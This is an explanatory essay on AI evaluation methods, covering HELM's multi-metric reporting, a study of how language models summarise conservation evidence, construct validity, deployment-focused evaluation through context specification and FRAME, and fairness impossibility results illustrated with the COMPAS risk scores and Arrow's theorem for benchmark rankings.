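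HELM also made models easier to compare. Before HELM, the average model had results for only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the original papers for two prominent models had no dataset in common. HELM raised coverage to 96.0%. The evaluation cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones.

The results give some support to both sides. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, and an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, came first on all three, so accuracy alone would have identified the same winner. But TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate at answering questions about stories, at 72.6%, and its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the team altered the inputs. On a dataset of tweets, the most accurate model's error was about 40% higher when predicting African American English than when predicting White English.

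The correlation is also less surprising than it looks, because HELM's robustness and fairness metrics both measure accuracy on altered inputs. Calibration is a different kind of quality, and its relationship to accuracy varied by benchmark. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag. Reporting a metric separately is most useful when it measures something the others don't.

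### What became of HELM

HELM always included some kind of summary. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes an early version that ranked 37 models by combining their results from all 16 scenarios. A slimmer successor dropped several of the metrics. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain in *HELM Lite* that they left out robustness and fairness because the simple versions they had used were so closely correlated with accuracy. They also left out calibration, the metric that had added the most independent information, because companies no longer supplied the probabilities needed to calculate it for many newer models.

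HELM Lite ranks models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged across scenarios. The team chose this over a simple average because its scenarios use different metrics, and an average of an exam mark and a translation score is hard to interpret. Win rates avoid that problem but don't reflect margins, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. They also depend on which models are compared, so adding a model can change the order of the others. GPT-4 led the first ranking, but Yi 34B, a much smaller model, was better at questions about stories, GPT-4 Turbo was better at medical exams, and Palmyra X V3 was better at translation. A translation agency that chose GPT-4 for its overall rank would have passed over a model that scored higher on HELM Lite's translation test.

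By late 2025, Stanford CRFM had separate flagship leaderboards for capabilities and safety. Its HELM Arabic leaderboard, presented that December, combines the two in a mean score for seven benchmarks, though it also reports the individual results. One of the seven tests safety and another tests knowledge of Arabic grammar, so a high grammar score can offset a low safety score in the mean.

According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM's software since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. This leaves the best-known attempt at separate reporting without results for the newest models. The policy doesn't give a reason for the change, so the change is not evidence that the approach failed.

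### Accurate summaries that leave things out

A December 2026 study by Radhika Agrawal, Sadiq Jaffer, Alec Christie and colleagues tests the argument on a task where a hidden trade-off could affect real decisions. Their preprint, called *Single metrics mislead when evaluating Large Language Models for evidence synthesis and decision-support*, examines how well AI models summarise evidence for people who manage wildlife and habitats. One of the team describes the work in a note, Madhavapeddy (2026), *Avoid being misled by single metrics when evaluating AI-driven evidence summaries*.

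The researchers gave 520 questions from conservation practitioners to four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2. One question asked about the benefits and harms of prescribed fire in North American forests. Each model could search Conservation Evidence, a database of studies on what works in conservation. It chose what to read and then wrote a summary. The researchers scored about 24,000 statements from these summaries, and they propose three measures for such work:

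- Coverage is how much of the relevant evidence the model found.
- Attribution is whether its claims accurately cite their sources.
- Faithfulness is whether those sources support the claims.

Three different models came first, depending on the measure. Gemini was the most faithful, with more than 90% of its statements supported by the sources it had read. It also ran less than half as many searches as the other models, read the fewest pages and wrote the shortest summaries. But it found only about half of the relevant evidence, compared with 65–73% for the other three. Gemini's two scores are very close to chatbot C's 0.90 and 0.50.

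A model can raise its faithfulness score by saying less, since a summary with a single supported claim is fully faithful. Gemini's answer about prescribed fire correctly described the effects on amphibians but missed evidence about mature and young trees. A forester who doubts a claim about amphibians can open the cited study, but would find it much harder to notice that the section on trees is missing. Readers are therefore least likely to catch omissions, which the faithfulness score doesn't measure.

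*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found the same weakness in a related task, extracting data from medical studies for meta-analysis (pooling the results of many trials). All the language models tested had high precision but poor recall, because they left out key information. Prompts tailored to the task raised recall by up to 15%. A developer who tracked only precision would have had little reason to look for such prompts.

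The choice of test can hide the problem too. *Can Large Language Models facilitate evidence-based decision support for conservation?* used multiple-choice exams based on the Conservation Evidence database and found that language models did about as well as human experts on 45 questions. But a multiple-choice exam supplies the possible answers, so it can't show what a model would leave out of a summary it wrote itself.

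There are some reasons for caution about the December study. Newer models have replaced all four it tested, though Madhavapeddy argues that the measures will still be relevant. Several of the researchers work on Conservation Evidence and are building AI tools on curated databases, and they recommend such tools over off-the-shelf chatbots. Coverage is also easier to measure with a curated database, because somebody has already collected the relevant studies, whereas nobody knows exactly how much evidence there is to find on the open web.

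The study also shows that three separate measures can still hide large differences between summaries, since each measure is an average over many of them. Kimi cited sources for nearly every statement in some summaries and for fewer than half in others, so its average describes neither group well. Carro and colleagues accept that a single quality number is easy to act on, but they note that knowing when and why a model fails is often much more important. For Kimi, that would mean looking at which questions produced the badly cited summaries.

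### Where the value judgement goes

One objection is that the hospital still has to buy one system. If the evaluator doesn't weigh the measures, the reader has to, and may do it carelessly or without telling anyone. Setting minimum levels instead of weights doesn't avoid this problem. A minimum of 0.60 on robustness eliminates chatbot C, and a minimum of 0.70 on accuracy eliminates D. Whoever sets the minimum therefore makes the choice, just as someone does by setting the weight on accuracy above or below 45%.

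More measures also give companies more to choose from in their advertising. Three of the four models in the conservation study came first on at least one measure, so three developers could each truthfully claim first place. The number of measures can also grow quickly. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of 134 papers on systems that back up their text with evidence, counted 300 evaluation metrics and describes the field as fragmented. If each paper reports its own selection, readers can't compare the systems, so separate reporting works only if everyone has to report the same core set.

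Ethayarajh and Jurafsky have a practical answer to the first part of the objection. They want leaderboards to require figures such as model size, speed and energy use, and to let users set their own weights. The leaderboard would then rank the models again for each user, who could also filter out any that were too large or too slow. A programmer working on an online game could put most of the weight on speed, while a researcher could put it on accuracy. Each would still get a single number to act on, based on the weights they had chosen. However, many users won't know what weights they want.

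Separate scores also help people find out whether they need to argue. If one member of a purchasing committee would give accuracy a weight of 50% and another would give it 80%, both should choose chatbot C. If their weights are 30% and 60%, they disagree about which chatbot to buy, and they know it is because they disagree about how much accuracy matters. They could not have learned either of these things from two averages of 0.70 and 0.68.

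Separate reporting only partly answers the objection, because it makes only part of the value judgement visible for other people to challenge. Published figures for recall and specificity show that buying System B means missing more melanomas, but they don't show why the hospital thought that was acceptable. To show that, the hospital has to publish its weights or minimum levels too. It then has a formula that produces a decision, which is what defenders of the single number wanted. The hospital can satisfy both sides by publishing the formula and the figures that go into it. If it publishes only one set of results, the separate figures are the better choice, because readers can use them to calculate a summary but couldn't recover them from the summary alone.

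Someone must still choose which measures to publish, and a quality that nobody measures gets no weight. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, finds that record scores often take priority over broader social concerns because of commercial and competitive pressures. The same pressures can affect a list of seven metrics. Liang and colleagues tried to address this by listing what HELM lacked, including measures of trustworthiness and tests in neglected English dialects. The list lets outsiders object to the gaps, but only to those the researchers had thought of. Microsoft's team, for example, discovered what confused PeopleLens wearers only when people used the device.

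## The case for defining performance with the people affected by a deployment

Some researchers think mistakes like the one with PeopleLens happen because evaluators work in the wrong order. Evaluators usually start with the metrics and datasets they already have, then argue about whether to combine the results. These researchers would start with the people who will use a system, answer for it or live with its decisions. They would ask them what success means where the system will be used, and then choose metrics. A hospital that did this might choose one metric or ten, but it would know why it had chosen them.

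### Measuring the wrong thing accurately

The main argument for defining performance with the people affected is about construct validity, or whether a metric measures what it is supposed to. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The software should pick the patients with the greatest needs, but needs are hard to measure, so many of the models predict the cost of care instead. Cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

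More metrics would not have exposed the problem if they all measured how well the model predicted costs. The model could have been accurate, well calibrated and robust and still have chosen the wrong patients. Somebody had to question the use of cost as a measure of health, and a patient who had gone without treatment could have explained why a small medical bill is not a sign of good health.

Jacobs and Wallach bring together seven aspects of construct validity from political science, education and psychology. Each gives an evaluator a question to ask:

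- Face validity: do the measurements look plausible?
- Content validity: does the metric cover the whole construct and nothing else? Cost fails because it also reflects access to care.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated?
- Discriminant validity: does it track something it shouldn't, as the cost predictions tracked race?
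- Predictive validity: does it predict related facts that went into neither the model nor the metric, such as patients' health?
- Hypothesis validity: do the measurements support interesting hypotheses about the construct?
- Consequential validity: what happens to people when somebody acts on the measurements?

A measure's agreement with other measures is reassuring only if those measures are valid. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two models that use arrests as a proxy for crimes will probably agree because they share the same flaw. Likewise, a school or hospital can't tell from correlations between AI benchmarks whether the common factor is what it needs.

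Some constructs, such as fairness, are also "essentially contested", which means that people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Some people take fairness to mean treating similar individuals alike, while others take it to mean treating groups alike. More data will not settle the disagreement, because it is about values. Jacobs and Wallach object to debating such questions through competing formulas, since this excludes the people whom the system is most likely to affect. That is a good reason to include those people, though it doesn't show how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

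### The museum of everything

Benchmarks presented as measures of general ability have a similar problem on a larger scale. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares them to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that supposedly holds everything in the world. Its oddly assorted rooms include one for carrots and one for things that tickle, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

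Their two main cases are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of tests of English language understanding. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and discarded some for practical reasons such as licensing or because models already did too well on them. The remaining tasks reflected what researchers found interesting at the time and did not systematically cover the skills that understanding a language requires. ImageNet's creators wanted to map the world of objects, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. A search for "wedding" in Hindi would have produced very different pictures.

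Raji and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom may want at least 99%. A model's average accuracy on the two tasks is of little use to the botanist or the mushroom picker, and adding more tasks doesn't help. Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context, and would study broader abilities with audits, error analysis and other methods.

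The ImageNot results limit this criticism, since they suggest that even an arbitrary collection of pictures can rank models reliably. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to the claims people base on them.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how common such weaknesses are beyond ImageNet and GLUE, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts removed 77 more and reviewed the remaining 445, answering a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark claimed to measure, its task, its scoring and the conclusions its creators drew.

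| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used a complete real-world task | under 10% |

Even the first figure is less encouraging than it looks, because 47.8% of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". The choice of questions can also distort a result. Mathematics exams that students take without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on a benchmark that reuses such an exam doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

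A benchmark's validity depends on the claim someone uses it to support. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, to be generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They are less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Scores have probably risen partly because test questions ended up in training data.

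The percentages are approximate. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but much larger errors would be needed to overturn the finding that few benchmarks use complete real tasks. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference.

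The findings of Bean and colleagues support criticism of current benchmarks better than they support involving the people affected by a deployment. Bean and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, more representative questions, better statistics and analysis of errors, all of which a research team could do without meeting anyone who will use the system. A defender of benchmarks could accept every finding and build better benchmarks. The case for involving affected people also needs either Jacobs and Wallach's point that some definitions depend on values, or evidence that people where the system is used know things that researchers don't.

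### From a workplace to a Context Brief

There is no settled way to turn local knowledge into measurements. OpenAI's *Evals drive next chapter of AI* acknowledges that no definitive process has yet emerged for making tests of one organisation's workflow. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a process called context specification, which takes place before anyone chooses a metric. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) make it the first of six stages in CIRCLE, a longer evaluation process that continues through planning, testing, analysis and reporting to monitoring after deployment.

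Holmes and colleagues explain the method with an imaginary, publicly owned rail company that is considering an AI hiring tool. The company has 1,000 employees and needs controllers, who do safety-critical work, in 20 regions. The tool ranks applicants before interview, and human resources (HR) staff can ask a chatbot about them. Its vendor promises faster and more consistent shortlists. Because the example is invented, it illustrates how the method should work but is not evidence that it does. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge this and call for trials in real organisations, where time, staff and money are limited.

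The team starts by listing who will decide on, use, oversee and be affected by the tool, what it is for, and how else people might use it. It also notes the company's constraints and habits, and gathers existing documents, logs and any relevant laws. This assumes that usable documents exist, but Holmes and colleagues recognise that they often don't.

The next step is elicitation, in which the team finds out what matters to people through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents. Some of this knowledge is explicit, such as a written hiring policy, but much of it is tacit, meaning that people know it but haven't written it down. For example, a policy might require staff to read every application, while a screener with 300 applications and two days might admit to reading only the first 40. Language models can search the documents and suggest topics, but learning about workarounds and time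 pressure usually requires talking to people. In the interview *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), Reva Schwartz calls this kind of work "old school" and says AI can support it but can't do it for you.

The result depends heavily on who is invited. Holmes and colleagues say the process should include people who stand to gain or lose from the choice of criteria. Yet the interviews in their example are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. Job applicants appear on a list of affected groups, but nobody interviews them, and the sample brief omits them from its list of stakeholders. An applicant might care most about whether a human read the application, or whether there is any way to appeal. Neither is among the four concerns the example measures.

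The proponents have a partial answer. Holmes and colleagues accept that office politics and culture can limit what people say and what the team records, and they want research on this. Schwartz and colleagues suggest recruiting people who don't use AI and giving their responses extra weight, so that enthusiasts don't dominate the results. This helps during testing, after somebody has already decided what to test.

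The next step after elicitation is systematisation, in which the team groups and filters the concerns and gives each one a name and a definition. In the rail example, a manager's question, "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?", comes under productivity. The definition matters because if productivity meant applications processed per hour, a tool that produced quick but useless rankings would score well. The manager's question is closer to the total staff time each application takes, including time spent correcting mistakes.

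The team then describes how the tool's behaviour could lead to the outcome people care about, and lists what an observer could count or record along the way. Holmes and colleagues call this step preliminary operationalisation. For instance, a ranking affects which applications staff see first. Staff who are short of time may start to trust whoever is at the top, even when the tool's criteria have little to do with handling a disrupted railway.

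All this goes into a document called the Context Brief. The rail company's brief records that staff can accept, override or escalate a ranking, that they have little time, and that they are getting into the habit of trusting the top candidates. It also lists open questions, such as how often staff override the tool and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself. The brief leaves the final metrics open, but it shows the people who design the evaluation what they need to find out and why, and helps managers decide whether to run a pilot.

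### From a worry about rework to a number

Holmes and colleagues match four concerns to constructs. The indicators below are examples that complete the chain, and some come from the unanswered questions in the sample brief.

| Concern | Construct | Possible indicator | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool create rework or save time? | Productivity | Share of applications that staff redo, and total staff time per application | Observation of use |
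| Do staff rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | How often staff override the ranking, and in which direction | Observation of use |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Whether anyone records an override and the reason for it | Workplace records |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Whether a ranking changes when only the applicant's name changes, and who reaches interview | Model outputs, then observation of use |

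Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, include error and rework rates among the measures they would like to collect. A rework rate answers the manager's question only in combination with the time that staff spend. Suppose a screener needs t minutes to assess an application without the tool. With the tool, a first check takes a minutes, and a share r of applications need another b minutes because the ranking or summary was no good. The average time is then

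time per application with the tool = a + r × b

and the tool saves time if this is less than t. If t is 10, a is 4 and b is 10, the tool saves time as long as staff redo fewer than 60% of applications. At 30% it saves three minutes per application, and at 70% it costs an extra minute. Two offices could use the same tool on similar applicants and end up on opposite sides of that line, perhaps because one requires a written reason for every rejection. The vendor's accuracy figure would not reveal the difference.

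A low rework rate can also mean that staff trust the ranking blindly and redo nothing, which makes the tool look excellent on this formula. The company therefore needs to look at overrides too, and perhaps ask experienced screeners to reassess a sample of applications without seeing the ranking. It should also consult the operations department and include a representative in the discussion, as the sample brief does, because a shortlist that saves HR an hour may produce a controller who can't cope when trains stop running.

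### What only people's use of a system can show

An evaluator can answer some of these questions alone, for example by changing only the names on a set of applications to see whether the rankings change, or by checking the chatbot's summaries against the originals. Holmes and colleagues call tests that run entirely on a computer "in silico", and observation in the place of use "in situ". In silico tests are easy to control and repeat. Evaluators can also add details about an imagined user to these tests, and Ai2's *Contextualized Evaluations* reports experiments on whether this changes the conclusions.

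Tests of outputs cannot show how often a tired screener overrides the ranking, because that depends on the screener as well as the model. Observing screeners at work can show this, but the results vary with the people, the season and the number of vacancies, and separating these causes takes more resources. Holmes and colleagues would choose the kind of evidence according to the construct being measured, rather than rank one kind above the other. They would use tests of outputs for behaviour that doesn't depend on users, and observation for problems such as over-reliance under pressure.

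Schwartz and Waters cite a field study of generative AI at work in which researchers found that employees juggled more tasks, took on a wider range of work and had more fragmented days. A company that looked only at what the models could do might have expected its staff to save time, and it could not have learned about these effects from the models' answers.

Interviews before deployment have limits too. PeopleLens wearers could hardly have warned Microsoft about confusing announcements before they had heard any. Schwartz, in *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, recommends repeated field tests in realistic scenarios and revising the definition of a construct, such as over-reliance, after seeing what people do. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a classroom chatbot. School leaders and teachers raise a general worry that the chatbot will replace their own judgement. The evaluators turn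 this into something they can observe, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes. If later monitoring shows that they picked the wrong behaviour, they revise the measure.

### FRAME and the problem of scale

Context specification comes from the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a programme at Virginia State University. It grew out of a working group that the non-profit Humane Intelligence launched in 2024. Schwartz and Waters describe two main parts. In a "testing sandbox", large panels of people use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks and report what they did, including when they ignored the system or gave up on it. Scripted chatbot sessions run through the same scenarios for comparison. A "metrics hub" turns the results into six kinds of indicator, covering who uses a system, how they work with it,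 how well it serves different groups, signs of harm, value to the organisation, and longer-term effects on society.

FRAME is partly a response to the objection that this kind of evaluation costs too much. Schwartz and colleagues concede that it is slower and more expensive than an automated benchmark, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. It requires people who can run interviews and design studies, and safeguards for participants. FRAME plans to recruit the panels and build the methods once, so that many organisations can share them. Sponsors can pay for trials of their own use cases, but Schwartz and Waters say sponsors' preferences do not determine the methods or what gets published.

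Smaller studies can take few resources. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* describes Cliniva, a women's health provider that wanted to extend its in-person support through a WhatsApp chatbot. Cliniva built a prototype that worked well enough and took it straight to users, whose reactions were more informative at that stage than further tuning of the model. Most of the teams IDinsight describes also tested their models, and how thoroughly they did so depended on the risk and their resources. The rail company could likewise ask staff to count overrides for a month before deciding whether it needs a larger study.

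Sharing the cost through FRAME also loses some of the context. To protect private data, FRAME recreates a workplace in its sandbox and recruits suitable participants, such as qualified nurses. Those nurses don't have the same colleagues, managers or backlog as the nurses on the ward that wants to buy the system. The sandbox might show that people tend to trust rankings when they are in a hurry, but the rail company would still have to watch its own HR office to find out whether its staff do.

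Another objection is that if every workplace defines success for itself, nobody can compare the results. A transport ministry might want to know whether the hiring tool works better than a rival that another rail company has tested. Schwartz and colleagues reply that sites can share constructs and metrics while interpreting the results locally. Schwartz and Waters plan to publish some headline indicators for everyone and let sponsors adapt the more detailed ones. The US standards agency NIST is trying a related approach in a pilot called ARIA. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the pilot combines experts' annotations with testers' feedback and arranges the results in a tree, so readers can start from a summary and look at the details underneath.

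These replies work only if sites share a construct's definition as well as its name. If one office counts a second glance at an application as rework and another counts only a full reassessment, their rework rates are not comparable. A shared definition would fix this, but it would give the people in each office less say in how performance is defined. The proponents want evidence that is both local and comparable, but they have not yet shown how much of one an evaluator must give up to get the other.

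FRAME has so far produced frameworks, plans and worked examples. The white paper by Schwartz and Waters reports no trial results, and the programme's website, Virginia State University's *FRAME*, listed none in November 2026. The case for FRAME therefore still depends on the arguments about validity and on other people's field studies. A direct test would give some organisations benchmark scores and others a Context Brief with observations from a pilot, then compare how their deployments turned out a year later.

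## Whether conflicting measures can all be satisfied at once

A court or hospital that asks everyone concerned what good performance means may end up with reasonable measures that no system can satisfy together. Sometimes the conflict is mathematical, so better engineering won't remove it. Fairness theorems show that a system often can't treat two groups equally on every measure. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, shows that no rule for combining rankings has all the properties people would like. How much this matters depends on how strongly the measures conflict, which varies a lot from case to case.

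### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that turns a criminal defendant's answers to a questionnaire into scores from 1 to 10, one of which estimates the risk of re-offending. In Broward County, Florida, officials used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores and compared them with what the defendants did next. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as re-offending. The first four rows of the table are its published counts.

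| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-offended, higher risk (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Re-offended, low risk (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not re-offend, higher risk (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Did not re-offend, low risk (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of re-offending | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate, FN / (FN + TP) | 28% | 48% |

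ProPublica argued that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not re-offend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did, white defendants were much more likely to be labeled low risk.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied with a different measure, predictive parity, which requires a tool to have the same precision in each group. COMPAS did well on it, at 63% and 59%. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same likelihood of re-offending whatever the defendant's race. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that COMPAS passed that test too.

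The two sides defined acceptable performance differently. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to re-offend, which precision measures. A defendant who will not re-offend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, which is the false positive rate.

Chouldechova shows what the gap in false positive rates can do to people. If a high score leads to a longer sentence, the average difference in sentence between black and white defendants who would not have re-offended is

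extra sentence × difference in false positive rates

If a high score adds 12 months, the 21-point gap in Broward County amounts to an average of about two and a half months per person. Some programmes instead give extra support to people with high scores. In those programmes, the more worrying figure would be the 48% of white re-offenders whom the tool labelled low risk, because they would miss that support.

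The gap remains despite two challenges to ProPublica's method. Some critics thought a cut-off of 4 was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance at 7 too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year dataset contained too many re-offenders, which raised the overall re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes precision, which depends on the base rate, but has little effect on the two error rates, because one is calculated only among people who re-offended and the other only among people who did not.

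### Why the error rates could not match

Chouldechova proved that no tool could have satisfied both sides in Broward County. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system catches recall × p × N real cases, and its precision determines how many false alarms come with them:

FP = TP × (1 − precision) / precision

Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p) × N people who are not real cases gives

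false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a tool that predicts re-offending has 60% precision and 60% recall in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, half the people re-offend. The tool correctly flags 300 of these 500 people and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, so its false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, 30% re-offend. The tool correctly flags 180 of these 300 people and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, so its false positive rate is 17%.

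The tool's designer can choose which measure differs between the groups. One option is to accept a false positive rate of 40% in the first group and 17% in the second. Another is to lower the first group's rate to 17%, but with precision still at 60%, the tool would catch only 26% of that group's re-offenders. The designer could also set recall at 60% and the false positive rate at 40% in both groups, but then precision in the second group would fall to 39%, meaning most of its higher-risk labels would be wrong.

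ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported on this work, but its headline overstates the proof. Equal precision and unequal base rates made some gap in error rates inevitable, but not one as large as COMPAS produced. If its overall precision of 61% and recall of 63% had applied to both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The real gap was wider because COMPAS identified 72% of black re-offenders and only 52% of white ones.

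Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% are real cases, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: real cases have the same average score in both groups.
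- Balance for the negative class: people who are not real cases have the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Let x be the average score of real cases and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

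which rearranges to p × (1 − x + y) = y. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Two different values of p can then satisfy the equation only if y = 0 and x = 1, which is perfect prediction.

Equal base rates don't guarantee a useful system either, because a tool could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, without distinguishing between people. A judge who estimated risks by intuition would face the same trade-off as software, since Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about how the scores arise.

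### How large the conflict has to be

A common reply to the impossibility results is that exact equality is unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible requirements if those requirements are relaxed slightly. They tested this on 18 real datasets, according to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), and concluded that the impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs people face in practice.

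This is compatible with the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which near-equality on all three conditions requires either nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but how near depends on the tolerance. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a bound that is easier to use. For a calibrated score it comes to

difference in base rates × average error ≤ weighted average of the two balance gaps

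The average error is the average distance between a person's score and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. The balance gaps are the differences between the groups' average scores, measured once among people who had the outcome and once among those who did not. With Broward County's 12-point difference in base rates and an average error of 0.4, the two gaps must average at least 4.8 percentage points. If the average error were 0.1, that average could be as low as 1.2 points. More accurate scores can therefore be fairer on these measures.

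When the condition is rare, the conflict can be very small. If System B had the same precision and recall for both sexes, its false positive rates at the German melanoma rates would be about 0.7% for women and 1.1% for men. The theorem still applies, but few patients would object to a difference of less than half a percentage point.

Broward County is a harder case, but it is still mathematically possible to keep the differences between groups small. Suppose officials allowed a difference of five points in precision, recall and false positive rate. A tool could meet all three limits with, for example, precision of 63% for black defendants and 58% for white defendants, recall of 45% and 50%, and false positive rates of about 28% and 23.5%. It is unclear whether anyone could build a sensible tool with these figures. It would also identify far fewer black re-offenders than COMPAS did, and a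 five-point difference in false positive rate would mean about 90 extra false alarms among the 1,795 black defendants who did not re-offend.

Statisticians can measure how much of each kind of inequality a system produces, but they can't say whether that inequality is acceptable. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that the relevant question for designers and regulators is how much inequality there is, since a large imbalance in errors is generally worse than a small one. EU law already requires some of these figures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that makers of high-risk systems must document accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall.

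Fairness and accuracy do not always conflict, and whether they do depends partly on how fairness is measured. If a tool must label the same share of each group as higher risk, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates, a result that Dai and Xiao credit to Zhao and Gordon. In Broward County, that minimum total is 12 percentage points. COMPAS was wrong about 36% of black defendants and 33% of white defendants, a total of 69 points, so the limit would have constrained only a much more accurate tool. Dai and Xiao also cite a study of several public-policy tasks in which correcting unequal recall barely reduced precision.

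The theorems also take the base rates as given, but these can change, and they can be wrong in ways that a proof about the scores can't reveal. ProPublica counted arrests, which miss some crimes and may reflect how closely the police watch a neighbourhood. If the police were more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same conduct, the real difference in base rates would be smaller than 12 points, and both sides' figures would be misleading.

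*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies them. It shows that the system can then have equal precision and equal error rates across groups, even if the groups face different circumstances. Chouldechova's formula still holds, so if the system raises any false alarms, achieving both requires the groups' base rates to end up equal. This might be realistic for tax compliance, where people know the rules and can respond to them, but is harder to imagine for melanoma.

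### Merging rankings from several tasks

Measures can also conflict even without comparing groups of people. A benchmark with several tasks produces several rankings, and its makers usually want to publish a single ranking. Debreu's theorem covers only one set of preferences, but the economist Kenneth Arrow studied what happens when several are combined.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply Arrow's theorem by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. One might want a rule for combining the tasks' rankings to meet four conditions:

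- It produces a consistent overall ranking for any combination of task rankings.
- If every task ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B, and other models make no difference.
- No single task always determines the result.

No rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three models and more than one task. Most benchmarks that use rankings do not meet the third.

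Suppose a benchmark has five tasks. On three of them, model A beats B and B beats C. On the other two, B beats C and C beats A. If only A and B are compared, A wins because it is better on three of the five tasks. The table shows how the win rates change when C is added.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
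| B | 2 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 70% |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | 20% |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. B beats C on all five tasks, so nobody choosing on these results would pick C. Including C still changes the winner, because A beats it on only three.

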